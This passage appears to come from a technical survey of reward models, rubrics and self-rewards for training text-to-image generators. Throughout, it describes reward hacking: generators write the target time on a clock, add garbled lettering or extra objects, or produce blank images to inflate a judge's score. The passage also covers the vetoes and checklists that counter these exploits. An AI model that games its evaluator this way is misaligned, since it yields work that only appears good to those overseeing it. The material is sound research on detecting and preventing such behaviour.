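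*RARE* (2026) documents this loss of usefulness in a language model that writes video scripts. As training went on, all eight scripts in a group got full marks on more and more of the initial criteria. To test whether new criteria help, the researchers continued training from the same model twice, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. On a fixed evaluation, the model trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

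In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) revise a language model's rubrics only when its scores stay saturated. This outperformed the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks without changing the judge's parameters. Both experiments used text, so they show only that an image rubric could become outdated in the same way.

The survey points out that frequent revision, like any other upgrade, makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare.

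### The criterion and the model that applies it

A VLM can misapply a criterion that people would understand. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search that uses a VLM's scores to steer an image as it is generated. One prompt asked for an analogue clock showing 4:45, and the VLM's criterion was whether the clock showed that time. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face, and the VLM gave it a high score.

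Two changes to the question helped. One was to make it longer and explicitly rule out such tricks. The other was to split it into simpler questions and add up the answers, which was more robust but needed more calls to the VLM. With GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues also found that simple questions about one object at a time worked better.

Better wording can't help if the VLM doesn't detect the fault. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares single images from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with a VLM's pick of the best of 16 images from the same generator before that training. A second VLM, used as a judge, missed much of the difference that people saw, because it accepted many of the wrong images that the first VLM had picked. Another judge of the same size, given the same questions, produced different estimates of the gap. One of the judges passed 92.1% of the correct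 images from the trained generator but only 86.4% of the correct picks from the untrained one.

The same rubric becomes a different evaluator when a different VLM applies it, so a developer who keeps the criteria but changes the VLM has to check again how well the evaluator agrees with human judgments.

### Steering a reward model with words

Text can also steer a reward model that gives only a number. A CLIP-based reward model converts the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and its score is proportional to their dot product. Changing the prompt therefore changes what the model rewards in the image. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use this in a method called Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). It scores each image twice, adding wanted words to the prompt the first time and unwanted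 words the second time:

relative reward = score with wanted words − score with unwanted words

Suppose an image scores 0.30 when the prompt begins with "realistic photo" and 0.27 when it begins with "CG render" (computer graphics). The relative reward is the difference, 0.03. If the reward model overrates reddish images and a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference is still 0.03, so the tint doesn't increase the generator's reward. The bias cancels completely only if it is equally strong with both phrases. If the reward model also associates red with photographs, some of the bias remains.

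SRPO is meant to reduce the need to retrain reward models for each new goal. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. Other researchers, such as Ma and colleagues with HPSv3, have dealt with such biases by collecting better images and retraining the reward model. With SRPO, a developer who wants brighter images or a comic-book style instead changes the words in the reward model's prompt.

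The method also includes a new training procedure, Direct-Align, which adds known noise to a finished image. Because the noise is known, Direct-Align can recover a clean version from any stage of denoising and use the reward's gradient even at the earliest steps. Older gradient-based methods train only on the last steps, where Shen and colleagues found that reward hacking is most common.

They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, as the reward model. Five annotators rated images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The table gives the share of "excellent" ratings and the average HPSv2.1 score. DanceGRPO is a reinforcement-learning method similar to Flow-GRPO.

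| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.289 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.297 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.289 |

When the generator was trained on HPSv2.1's ordinary score, people rated its images slightly worse. With the relative reward, the share of excellent ratings for realism rose almost fivefold. The average HPSv2.1 score didn't change, so the ordinary score could not have led the generator to these images. Training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

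An old reward model can therefore contain useful knowledge that its usual score does not reflect. But the developers had chosen words to promote realism, and faithfulness to the prompt did not improve. GenEval accuracy fell slightly, from 67.8% to 66.5%. Shen and colleagues tested SRPO with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1, but did not compare it with training on a newer reward model such as HPSv3, so the experiment cannot show whether changing the words works as well as retraining.

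The reward model must also have learned the words in training. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training data, gave the best control. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training with it produced grid-like artefacts and little overall improvement. Combining a rare word with common ones, such as "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting", helped. If a style appeared after the reward model was trained, there might be no words that work, and the developer would have to retrain the model.

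### Checklists around a preference model

Ban and colleagues combine a preference model with written checks. The preference model is a VLM with 27 billion parameters and an added scoring layer, trained on about 5 million Arena votes. Before training, they removed votes from careless users. During training, they slightly changed the images' colours and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such details.

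The preference model measures general appeal well but gives too little weight to the prompt. When FLUX.2-dev was trained on it alone, the images became less faithful to the prompt, though their aesthetic quality did not decline. A faithfulness checklist of yes/no questions corrects for this. If a picture has no dog, the question about the dog's colour automatically counts as "no". Yu and Lu's method, CAST, gives each yes/no question its own advantage, whereas Ban and colleagues average the answers.

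A generator can exploit this checklist too, by adding objects that make a "yes" more likely. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist for unwanted content, with questions such as whether the background is plain.

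But an empty background is wrong for many prompts, so a language model sorted the prompts by how much freedom they leave, and the second checklist counts only for the strictest 31%. For example, "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, while a request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background specifies it. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts to check the sorting, and in 89.5% of cases they agreed with the language model on whether the prompt was strict.

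### How the veto works

After the first training run, Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the trained generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled lettering that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photorealism when a prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector question for each exploit. The VLM checks for lettering by looking at a single image, but for photorealism it compares the image with one the untrained generator made for the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge from a single picture.

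The answers act as a veto on the preference score:

new preference = preference − veto × max(preference, 0)

The veto is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A veto of 1 subtracts max(preference score, 0) from the preference score, so 1.2 becomes 0 and −0.5 stays the same. The faithfulness score doesn't change, so the total for an image with 1.2 for preference and 0.4 for faithfulness drops from 1.6 to 0.4.

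The preference scores are centred on the batch average, so a score of 0 means average. The veto removes the benefit of an exploit without punishing it further. If the other images for the same prompt are all below average, the vetoed image can still get a positive advantage.

A simpler design would add a separate reward for passing the detectors. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, a generator trained that way beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 52.6% of comparisons, while one trained with the veto won 63.5%. Ban and colleagues argue that a reward for passing would give the generator another target to exploit.

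### What the checks contributed

The next table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original on 1,000 prompts, according to two automated judges. Each row before the last adds one part. The version in the last row averages the parameters of two generators, one trained with the veto and one without.

| Reward | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
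|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| With faithfulness checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With checklist for unwanted content | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The margins of error are about ±2.5 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs because Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. They also chose the best of five checkpoints by its Gemini result on these same prompts, so the Gemini figures are somewhat too high. On 791 other prompts, the final version won 60.1%.

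The checklists helped. For the Arena model, the win rate was 64.2% when the checklist for unwanted content was applied only to strict prompts and 60.5% when it was applied to every prompt. Using the faithfulness checklist as the only reward was harmful, with a win rate of 36.6%. A recipe that combined older evaluators, including PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, had a win rate of 29.0%, so adding more old evaluators did not make up for the lack of a well-designed reward.

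The veto changed which comparisons the generator won, but it raised the overall win rate in only one of the four columns, and only slightly. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it. But the version with the veto lost clearly on 234 prompts and the version without it on 204, and only 92 of those prompts were the same. Averaging the two generators preserved some of the strengths of each.

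People's votes on Arena confirm the overall improvement. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1132.8 ± 14, and the final version 1202.1 ± 13. If the two errors are independent, the 69-point gain has a margin of error of about 19, so the true gain is probably between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% to 62% of direct comparisons. The version without the veto was rated 1190.3. Its 12-point gap from the final version is within the margin of error, so the votes don't establish that the veto helped.

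Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, gained only about 20 points from the two checklists and a lettering reward, with a margin of about 14. Ban and colleagues saw no clear exploits in its images and did not use a veto.

This kind of veto covers only exploits that someone has found and described. If a new one emerges during the next run, such as a repeated background pattern, the detectors cannot catch it until a person looks at the failures again.

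### A 2023 preference model inside a newer system

PickScore, from 2023, was trained on about a tenth as many choices as the Arena model. If preference models went out of date quickly, PickScore should have done much worse in the same system, but the results for the final FLUX.2-dev versions are mixed. The Arena model leads by 3.4 points with Gemini as the judge, which is within the margins of error, and PickScore leads by 5.1 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, which is outside them. There are no separate Arena ratings for versions trained with the two models, so human votes can't be used to resolve the disagreement.

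With the two checklists and the lettering reward, training with the newer Arena model improved Ideogram-4 more than training with PickScore. The Arena-trained version beat the original in 55.3% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% of those judged by GPT-5.4, compared with 53.7% and 52.5% for the PickScore-trained version. This fits the idea that a stronger generator needs a better evaluator. But when preference was the main reward, without the checklists, PickScore did less damage to Ideogram-4 than the Arena model did, according to both judges.

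Ban and colleagues also tested how much preference data the Arena model needs. They took versions of it from different points in its training and used each one, with the checklists, to train FLUX.2-dev. The generator trained with the 10,000-vote version won 53.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini. The win rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full dataset, so most of the improvement came from the first 100,000 votes. A developer who wants to refresh a preference model may therefore need far fewer than 5 million votes, if the base model is strong and checklists handle the details of the prompt.

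### Learning criteria from examples

The Arena detectors came from people studying failures, while other methods derive criteria automatically from preference pairs. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a VLM examines a pair that the current rubric ranks incorrectly, identifies what the rubric lacks, and writes a new criterion. A statistical procedure then weights each criterion and drops those that add little. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also extracts rubrics from preference pairs and has a VLM with fixed parameters apply them during training. People can read and edit these rubrics, unlike the preferences that a reward model trained on the same pairs would store in its parameters.

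*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites an evaluator's criteria for image editing using only 100 examples. Each example has a source image, an instruction, and several edits that people have ranked. A Claude language model, called the orchestrator, manages a library of two kinds of text. "Skills" are criteria, such as a rule to penalise bad blending but not a surreal scene that follows the instruction. "Tools" are step-by-step procedures for specific checks, such as reading all the text in an image and comparing its spelling with the instruction. A separate VLM, whose parameters never change, uses these texts to rank the edits.

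The library starts empty and grows through repeated attempts:

1. The VLM ranks the edits in about 70 of the examples.
2. The orchestrator compares the rankings with people's and looks for the cause of each error. A missing criterion calls for a new skill, and a misread image calls for a new or better tool.
3. The orchestrator adds, changes or removes an entry in the library.
4. The VLM tries the new library on the other 30 or so examples. The change stays only if accuracy improves.

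The library peaked at 13 entries, but the best version had only seven (three skills and four tools). Of the proposed changes to tools, 41.4% passed the test in step 4, compared with only 8.1% of the proposed changes to skills. This suggests that giving the VLM a procedure for looking at an image was more often useful than giving it another criterion.

Accuracy on the 30 examples rose from 42.5% to 62.5%. This overstates the improvement, because the process made 77 attempts and kept the library that did best on those same examples. Tests on other data are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues averaged four tests, some of which required ranking three or four edits, so their figures are lower than they would be for simple pairs.

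| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% |
| Same VLM, trained on 200,000 pairs (EditReward) | 42.0% |
| Same VLM, with the library | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the library | 47.4% |

The library improved both VLMs, so the written criteria carried over from one to the other. It also beat EditReward, which used 2,000 times as many examples. However, the two were equally accurate at ranking four edits, and the library led by less than one point on pairs from EditReward's own benchmark.

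When RewardHarness provided the reward for training a small image editor with Flow-GRPO, the editor's score on ImgEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark, rose from 3.32 to 3.52. With EditReward, it rose to 3.45. RewardHarness raised the score for changing backgrounds from 3.47 to 4.22, but the score for removing objects fell from 2.90 to 2.19, a larger drop than with EditReward. The final library stayed fixed during this training, so it could not be revised to address the decline. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that the method works for text-to-image generation, and it depends on a capable language model to diagnose the errors.

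### Asking about the generator's current weaknesses

A developer can also change which prompts the evaluator sees, and with them the questions it has to answer. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, a different team from the one behind RewardHarness, automate this. Before training begins, language models write a test set of 2,609 prompts, each with up to ten criteria. The test set then stays the same. Training proceeds in rounds:

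1. The generator makes images for 120 prompts drawn at random from the test set, and GPT-4.1-mini checks them against the criteria.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the results and looks for recurring weaknesses, such as miscounting.
3. GPT-5.4 writes 480 new training prompts, mostly about the weaknesses, and GPT-4.1-mini writes criteria for them.
4. The generator trains on the new prompts for 20 steps, with the share of criteria that each image meets as the reward.

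Rewriting the criteria helps when every image already meets the old ones. Once a generator reliably draws three cups, it learns nothing from more prompts about three cups, so the next round can mostly use harder prompts. A minority of the prompts still cover what the generator does well. Training on only the hardest skills gave slightly worse results.

Training with a rubric reward raised the average score of Lens, a recent text-to-image generator, from 57.1 to 71.3 across five benchmarks. Training with the same kind of reward on prompts chosen by experts reached 68.6. The benchmarks include GenEval and a test of lettering, and none of their prompts were used in training.

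Continual diagnosis contributed much less. A version that kept writing new prompts but examined the generator only in the first round reached 70.3. Continual diagnosis therefore accounts for about one point of a 14-point gain, and even that is uncertain because it rests on one pair of runs.

The match between prompts and generator seems to matter more. FLUX.1-dev reached 75.1% on GenEval after training on prompts written for its own weaknesses, and 67.9% after training on prompts written for Lens. The test set used for diagnosis also had a large effect. Lens scored 88.7% on GenEval when it was diagnosed with GenEval's own prompts and 85.9% when it was diagnosed with the broad test set, but the GenEval prompts led to an average of only 66.5 over the five benchmarks.

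APT changes the questions but keeps the same judge. GPT-4.1-mini both looks for weaknesses and scores the training images, so a fault it cannot detect is missed at both steps. If it misses bent tennis rackets, the diagnosis will not mention them, and nothing will direct GPT-5.4 to write prompts about them. Even if a prompt happens to involve tennis, GPT-4.1-mini will score bent rackets as highly as straight ones.

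## Training without a separate evaluator

Almost all the methods so far depend on an evaluator that is separate from the generator and can miss faults or go out of date. Some researchers instead derive the reward from the generator itself. This self-reward changes with the generator, so in principle developers never have to upgrade it.

The proposals differ in where the training signal comes from. Developers can train the generator directly on preference pairs, or reward it for high or low confidence in its own images. If the model can also interpret images, they can have it score the ones it generates. All of these methods still depend on outside information, which includes at a minimum prompts and the captioned images from the generator's original training.

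### The reward inside preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method AGFSync used, makes the preferred image in each pair more likely relative to the other one. It needs no reward model, but a generator trained this way contains one. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, work out this implicit reward for Diffusion-DPO, the version of the method for diffusion models. (They are not the team behind GARDO.) For two images with the same prompt, the difference in reward depends only on this quantity:

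implicit reward = β · log(probability under the trained generator / probability under the reference model)

As in the KL penalty, the reference model is the original generator and β is a constant. An image's implicit reward is 0.69β if training has doubled its probability and −0.69β if training has halved it.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO estimates the reward from errors in predicting noise. It adds known noise to the image, has both networks predict that noise, and compares their squared errors:

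implicit reward ≈ (β / 2) · (reference model's error − trained generator's error)

Suppose β is 5,000, the value in SAIL. For image A, the reference model's error is 0.1002 and the trained generator's is 0.1000, so the reward is 0.5. For image B, the errors are 0.1500 and 0.1501, so the reward is −0.25. The difference of 0.75 gives image A a 68% chance of being preferred. Training then applies the same Bradley-Terry loss as for ordinary reward models.

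Old preference pairs can therefore become outdated, just as an evaluator can. A pair of images from an early version of Stable Diffusion can be used to train a newer generator to prefer the better of two badly drawn hands, but it does little to correct the subtler faults in the newer generator's own pictures. He and colleagues point out that the mismatch also grows during training, because the generator changes while the dataset stays the same. A developer who trains without a reward model may therefore still need new pairs.

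### New pairs from a small human seed set

SAIL uses the implicit reward to label new pairs automatically:

1. The generator trains by Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, a random 6% of the usable pairs in the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset.
2. It then makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts. The implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of noise, ranks the images, and the best and worst become a new pair.
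3. The generator trains on a mixture of the new pairs and the human ones, and the cycle repeats from step 2 with other prompts.

The table uses 500 test prompts to compare SAIL with Diffusion-DPO trained on all 851,000 human pairs. SAIL ran for three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two on SDXL.

| Generator and training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
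| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 | 5.38 |
| All human pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 26.57 | 5.48 |
| 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 | 5.42 |
| 50,000 human pairs, then SAIL | 21.00 | 0.233 | 26.75 | 5.49 |
| SDXL, original | 22.13 | 0.689 | 26.80 | 6.04 |
| All human pairs | 22.59 | 0.934 | 27.27 | 6.02 |
| 50,000 human pairs | 22.40 | 0.871 | 27.08 | 6.04 |
| 50,000 human pairs, then SAIL | 22.51 | 0.984 | 27.32 | 6.16 |

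SAIL beat training on the full human dataset on three of the four measures but not on PickScore, despite the consistent advantage claimed in the abstract. PickScore was trained on the same collection of user choices, so it probably favours a generator trained on all of them. It is also the measure closest to what those users wanted. On PickScore, SAIL's own labels closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small and full datasets for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a little over half of it for SDXL.

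In another experiment, He and colleagues started from a generator already trained on all the human pairs. Two rounds of SAIL raised its PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27 and its ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.430. The new labels added no human judgement, so the improvement must have come from applying the old judgements to newer images, or from the extra prompts and training. This is some evidence that the old images, and not only the number of human labels, had limited the generator.

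The human pairs were still needed after the first round. When He and colleagues left them out of the mixture, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 in the second round instead of rising to 20.95. Images from different starting noise began to look alike, and the implicit reward became overconfident, with scores above 90%. It also became less accurate at ranking images, so the pairs it labelled for the next round were worse. The other scores still rose without the human pairs, but by less.

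### Confidence as a reward

A generator's confidence in its images can serve as a reward without any human labels. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) proposes SOLACE, a method that measures this confidence by having the generator add noise to an image it has just made and then try to predict that noise. Unlike Adv-GRPO, SOLACE needs no reference images.

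In flow matching, the predicted velocity is an estimate of noise − image, so adding the image back gives an estimate of the noise:

estimated noise = predicted velocity + image

confidence = −log(average squared error of the estimate)

In the earlier example, a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise value is −0.4 and the correct velocity is −1.2. If the network predicts −1.1, its estimate of the noise is −0.3, the squared error is 0.01 and the confidence is 4.6. If it predicts −0.8, its estimate is 0, the squared error is 0.16 and the confidence is 1.8. SOLACE averages the error over eight samples of noise and the confidence over several noise levels. All the images in a group receive the same noise, so their scores are comparable.

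A network trained on real, captioned pictures should recover noise more easily from an image that looks real and fits its prompt. Kim and Cho checked this by making images of different quality with one generator. They varied the number of denoising steps and the use of guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Average confidence was 0.31 for ten steps without guidance, 0.52 for ten steps with guidance, and 0.98 for twenty steps with guidance. These are large differences in quality, but reinforcement learning has to rank images that the generator made with identical settings.

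Each cell in the next table gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score before and after training with SOLACE, which used Flow-GRPO with confidence as the reward. In the last three rows, the generator had already trained against another evaluator.

| Earlier training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% → 71% | 61% → 67% | 22.34 → 22.41 |
| GenEval's detector | 95% → 92% | 65% → 71% | 22.51 → 22.50 |
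| Text reader | 67% → 72% | 92% → 89% | 22.41 → 22.45 |
| PickScore | 54% → 77% | 68% → 70% | 23.50 → 22.73 |

In the last row, training against PickScore had reduced GenEval accuracy from 65% to 54%, and SOLACE then raised it to 77%. However, SOLACE also removed about two-thirds of the earlier gain in PickScore, which is more than the "mild" loss that the paper describes.

Kim and Cho also collected about 3,600 responses from 40 people, who favoured the SOLACE images over the original generator's for both appearance and faithfulness. They still list weak agreement with human preference as a limitation, and confidence cannot steer the generator toward a particular goal, such as a certain style. Results on other generators were mixed. FLUX.1-dev's text accuracy rose from 61% to 65% while its GenEval score stayed at 66%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large improved on both, but its ImageReward score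 fell from 0.70 to 0.65.

Confidence is open to reward hacking too. Noise is easiest to recover from a blank picture, and Kim and Cho's generator learned to make blank or textureless images when they trained it on all the denoising steps or generated the training images without guidance. The KL penalty alone did not prevent this, but training on only the last 60% of the steps and keeping guidance on did.

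### Uncertainty as a reward

*IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) rewards a generator for low certainty. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who revised rubrics during training.) The generator is again Janus-Pro, which here writes a description of the scene before choosing the pieces of the image from a fixed vocabulary. At every choice, it assigns a probability to each item in the vocabulary. IRIS measures certainty as the KL divergence between a uniform distribution, in which every item is equally likely, and the model's distribution.

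With a vocabulary of four items, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a certainty of 0.43, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.05. The reward is the negative of the certainty, so the flatter distribution gets a higher reward (−0.05 instead of −0.43). The total covers both the description and the image.

Chen and colleagues chose this direction after seeing how other rewards affected certainty. Training a language model on mathematics raised its certainty, but training Janus-Pro against a mixture of four external evaluators lowered its certainty about the pieces of its images. Janus-Pro's high-certainty images tended to be plain and uniform, while its low-certainty ones had more detail. Rewarding certainty about the image made the results worse within a few hundred training steps.

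IRIS's effect on WISE scores depended heavily on the size of the generator. It raised the smaller Janus-Pro by 9.7 points, about as much as ORM or HPSv2 with the detector did. It raised the larger one by only 0.2, much less than either, although the abstract says that IRIS outperforms individual external rewards. These results can be compared with those in Hong and colleagues' study of reward hacking, which shares two authors with IRIS, because both papers report the same scores for HPSv2, the detector and ORM.

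That gain of 0.2 points came from better realism and aesthetic scores, which outweighed a drop in consistency with the prompt from 43.4 to 42.1. IRIS did better on TIIF-Bench, a test of following instructions. With long instructions, the larger generator gained 3.1 points, twice as much as it gained from training against the four evaluators together.

A reward for uncertainty can also be hacked, since a generator that picked every piece at random would get the highest possible reward. When Chen and colleagues maximised the reward directly by gradient descent, the images became meaningless. This did not happen with GRPO in their 800-step runs. They suggest that the generator stayed close to sensible images because GRPO only reinforces the most uncertain of the images the generator has already made.

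### How opposite rewards can both help

SOLACE rewards confidence in generators that start from noise, and IRIS rewards uncertainty in a generator that builds an image piece by piece. These experiments don't show whether the type of generator determines which reward works, because no generator received both rewards and the two scores measure different things.

SOLACE measures how well the finished image fits what the network has learned about pictures for that prompt. IRIS measures how many options were open while the image was being made, regardless of which one the generator chose. A crowded street market could score high on both, because many different stalls and faces were possible at each point, yet the finished scene may look plausible. To find out whether the type of generator matters, researchers would have to apply comparable scores to both types. For Janus-Pro, the probability of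 the pieces it chose would be closer to SOLACE's score than the flatness of its distributions is.

The failures also suggest that the two types of generator are less different than their rewards imply. Too much confidence leads to plain images in both. Kim and Cho's generator produced blank pictures when it was unconstrained, and Janus-Pro's most certain pictures were uniform. Complete uncertainty produces noise, so the best level of confidence is presumably somewhere in between. Whether a generator needs more or less confidence could therefore depend on its initial confidence and how it samples its images.

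This weakens the claim that these rewards need no external evaluator. Nothing inside a generator indicates whether its confidence should go up or down. Chen and colleagues used four external evaluators to settle the question and to compare versions of IRIS. Kim and Cho likewise compared settings using GenEval, text accuracy and preference models. A developer with a new generator might have to repeat such tests.

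### A model that scores its own pictures

A unified multimodal model can both interpret and generate images. It can often tell that an image does not match a prompt even when it cannot generate a correct one itself. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train Bagel, an open unified model.

 Training has three steps:

1. Bagel makes images for a set of prompts, and a separate segmentation model marks out regions that may contain objects.
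2. Bagel's image-reading part matches the regions to the prompt and scores each one from −1 to 1, with a written reason. It also gives the whole image a score, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1.
3. The image-making part trains on its own pictures, with a different weight for each region.

With the best setting that Jin and colleagues found, the weight works out as:

weight = whole-image score × region score + 0.5

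If the whole image scores 0.8, a region with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.9, and the generator learns to draw it in a similar way. In the same image, a badly distorted region with a score of −0.9 gets a weight of −0.22, which pushes the generator away from what it drew. Oddly, a poor whole-image score weakens the penalties. If the whole image scores 0, every region has a weight of 0.5, and the generator still learns to imitate the image.

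Jin and colleagues also replaced Bagel's reading part with external judges. The scores below are from T2I-CompBench, with Bagel generating written reasoning before each image.

| Source of the scores | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.46 |
| UnifiedReward, a separate reward model | 85.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters | 87.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters | 88.01 |
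| Bagel itself | 88.37 |

The gain from self-scoring is 3.91 points. The abstract reports a larger gain, from 82.18 to 88.37, but it compares Bagel before training without written reasoning to Bagel after training with written reasoning.

Self-scoring did about as well as a much larger external judge. Its 0.36-point lead is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but even a tie is notable because a Qwen2.5-VL model also scored the test. If models from the same family score images similarly, the test should have favoured training with the external judges. The design of the reward mattered more than the choice of judge. Without the whole-image score, training with the 32-billion-parameter judge reached only 85.53.

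### The probability of the prompt

Asking a model for a score introduces the problem of how to word the question. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, avoid this with a method called GvU. It shows the finished image to the model's reading part and measures how likely that part would be to produce the original prompt as text. The prompt consists of L tokens, which are words or parts of words:

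reward = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L)

Each p is the probability of the next prompt token, given the image and the tokens before it. The logarithm of this reward is the mean log-likelihood of the prompt given the image. Taking the mean stops long prompts from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The reward is their geometric mean, 0.42. If the object has the wrong colour and the probability of the colour word drops from 0.6 to 0.05, the reward falls to 0.18. This reward covers every word in the prompt, while a VLM that answers yes or no would need a separate question about the colour.

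Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni, a unified model, with GRPO on 50,000 prompts about objects, their numbers and their positions. Its GenEval score rose from 68% to 81%, and its score on the harder GenEval++, which is graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 28.2% to 40.4%. On that benchmark, accuracy on prompts that combine positions and counts rose from 15.0% to 52.5%, but accuracy on plain counting fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Judging by the scores, each category seems to have only 40 images, so the fall in counting would be four images and could be chance.

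To test whether the reward responds to details, Pan and colleagues removed words for numbers, colours and positions from the prompts. When they scored the same images again, the reward fell. However, removing words also changes how predictable the remaining ones are. A stricter test would change only one word, such as "three" to "four".

The formula could also reward images that make the prompt easy to guess for the wrong reason. If the generator wrote the prompt across the image, a model that reads text well would assign the prompt a high probability. Earlier generators exploited external VLMs in similar ways, as with the misspelt caption above the turtles. The part of a unified model that reads images has no special protection against this.

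### Whether judging is easier than making

The case for training an image model on its own judgments depends on two assumptions: that the model judges images better than it makes them, so its judgments can improve its generation, and that its judging keeps up as its generation improves.

GvU provides some evidence that the gap between a model's ability to judge images and its ability to make them drives the improvement. Pan and colleagues trained a weaker version of X-Omni that was slightly better than the regular version at understanding images (50.7 compared with 49.8 on MMT-Bench) but much worse at making them. Training raised its GenEval score by 138%, from 21% to about 50%, while the regular version's score rose by only 19%. But a generator that starts at 21% has more room to improve under any reasonable reward, and the weaker version still ended below the regular version's starting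 score.

A model that judges images better than it draws them may still be a poor judge of its own images. Suppose a generator gets 65% of its images right, and its judging part accepts 90% of the right images and 10% of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted images are then right, so the scores are very informative. Now suppose the judging part misunderstands many of the same prompts as the drawing part, and so accepts 60% of the wrong images. Only 74% of the accepted images are then right, little better than the 65% without a judge. The extent to which the two parts share errors can therefore matter more than the judge's average accuracy on images the model didn't generate.

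The drawing and reading parts of a model probably share some faults. If both parts learned from captions that confuse two species of bird, the model will draw the wrong bird and accept it. The results with Bagel suggest that this problem is not overwhelming. On a set of saved images, Bagel's scores correlated at 0.58 with those of the final Qwen evaluator, compared with 0.43 for the external judge. Jin and colleagues' other test model, BLIP3o, keeps its reading part frozen and more separate from the drawing part, but it gained only 1.1 points from self-scoring. More separation did not bring a larger gain here, although the two models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

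T2I-CompBench and GenEval also mainly test for faults that are easy to describe in words, such as wrong objects, colours, numbers or positions. A model could judge these well and still miss a bent tennis racket, as ORM did in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Detecting such faults may be no easier for a model than avoiding them when it generates an image.

### Whether the judge improves with the generator

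SRUM does not test the second premise, because its judge, though part of the same model as the image generator, stays frozen during the run. Bagel scores all the images before training begins, and only the image-making part learns from the stored scores. After training, the model's understanding was almost unchanged. Its score went from 55.3 to 55.2 on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and from 69.3 to 70.0 on MMVP, which tests visual details. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the process could be repeated, but the judge would have to be improved some other way.

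In GvU, training does change the network that judges, but there is little sign that it makes the judge better. Pan and colleagues report that better drawing strengthened fine-grained understanding, citing gains of 1.4 to 5.1 points on five subtasks of MMT-Bench. But the overall score rose by only 0.16 points, so the other subtasks must have stayed flat or declined on balance. Some of the gains may come from a handful of questions. For example, a rise from 38.46% to 42.31% matches going from 10 to 11 correct answers out of 26. The trained model also did slightly worse on five of six other tests of understanding.

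SOLACE offers the best evidence for using a scorer that changes during training. Kim and Cho compared training with confidence scores from the current generator against training with scores from a frozen copy of the original. Text accuracy rose from 61% to 67% with the changing scorer but stayed at 61% with the frozen one. GenEval accuracy was also two points lower with the frozen scorer. Kim and Cho suspect that the generator's confidence becomes more reliable as its images improve, but the comparison does not measure whether the changing scorer's rankings came closer to people's.

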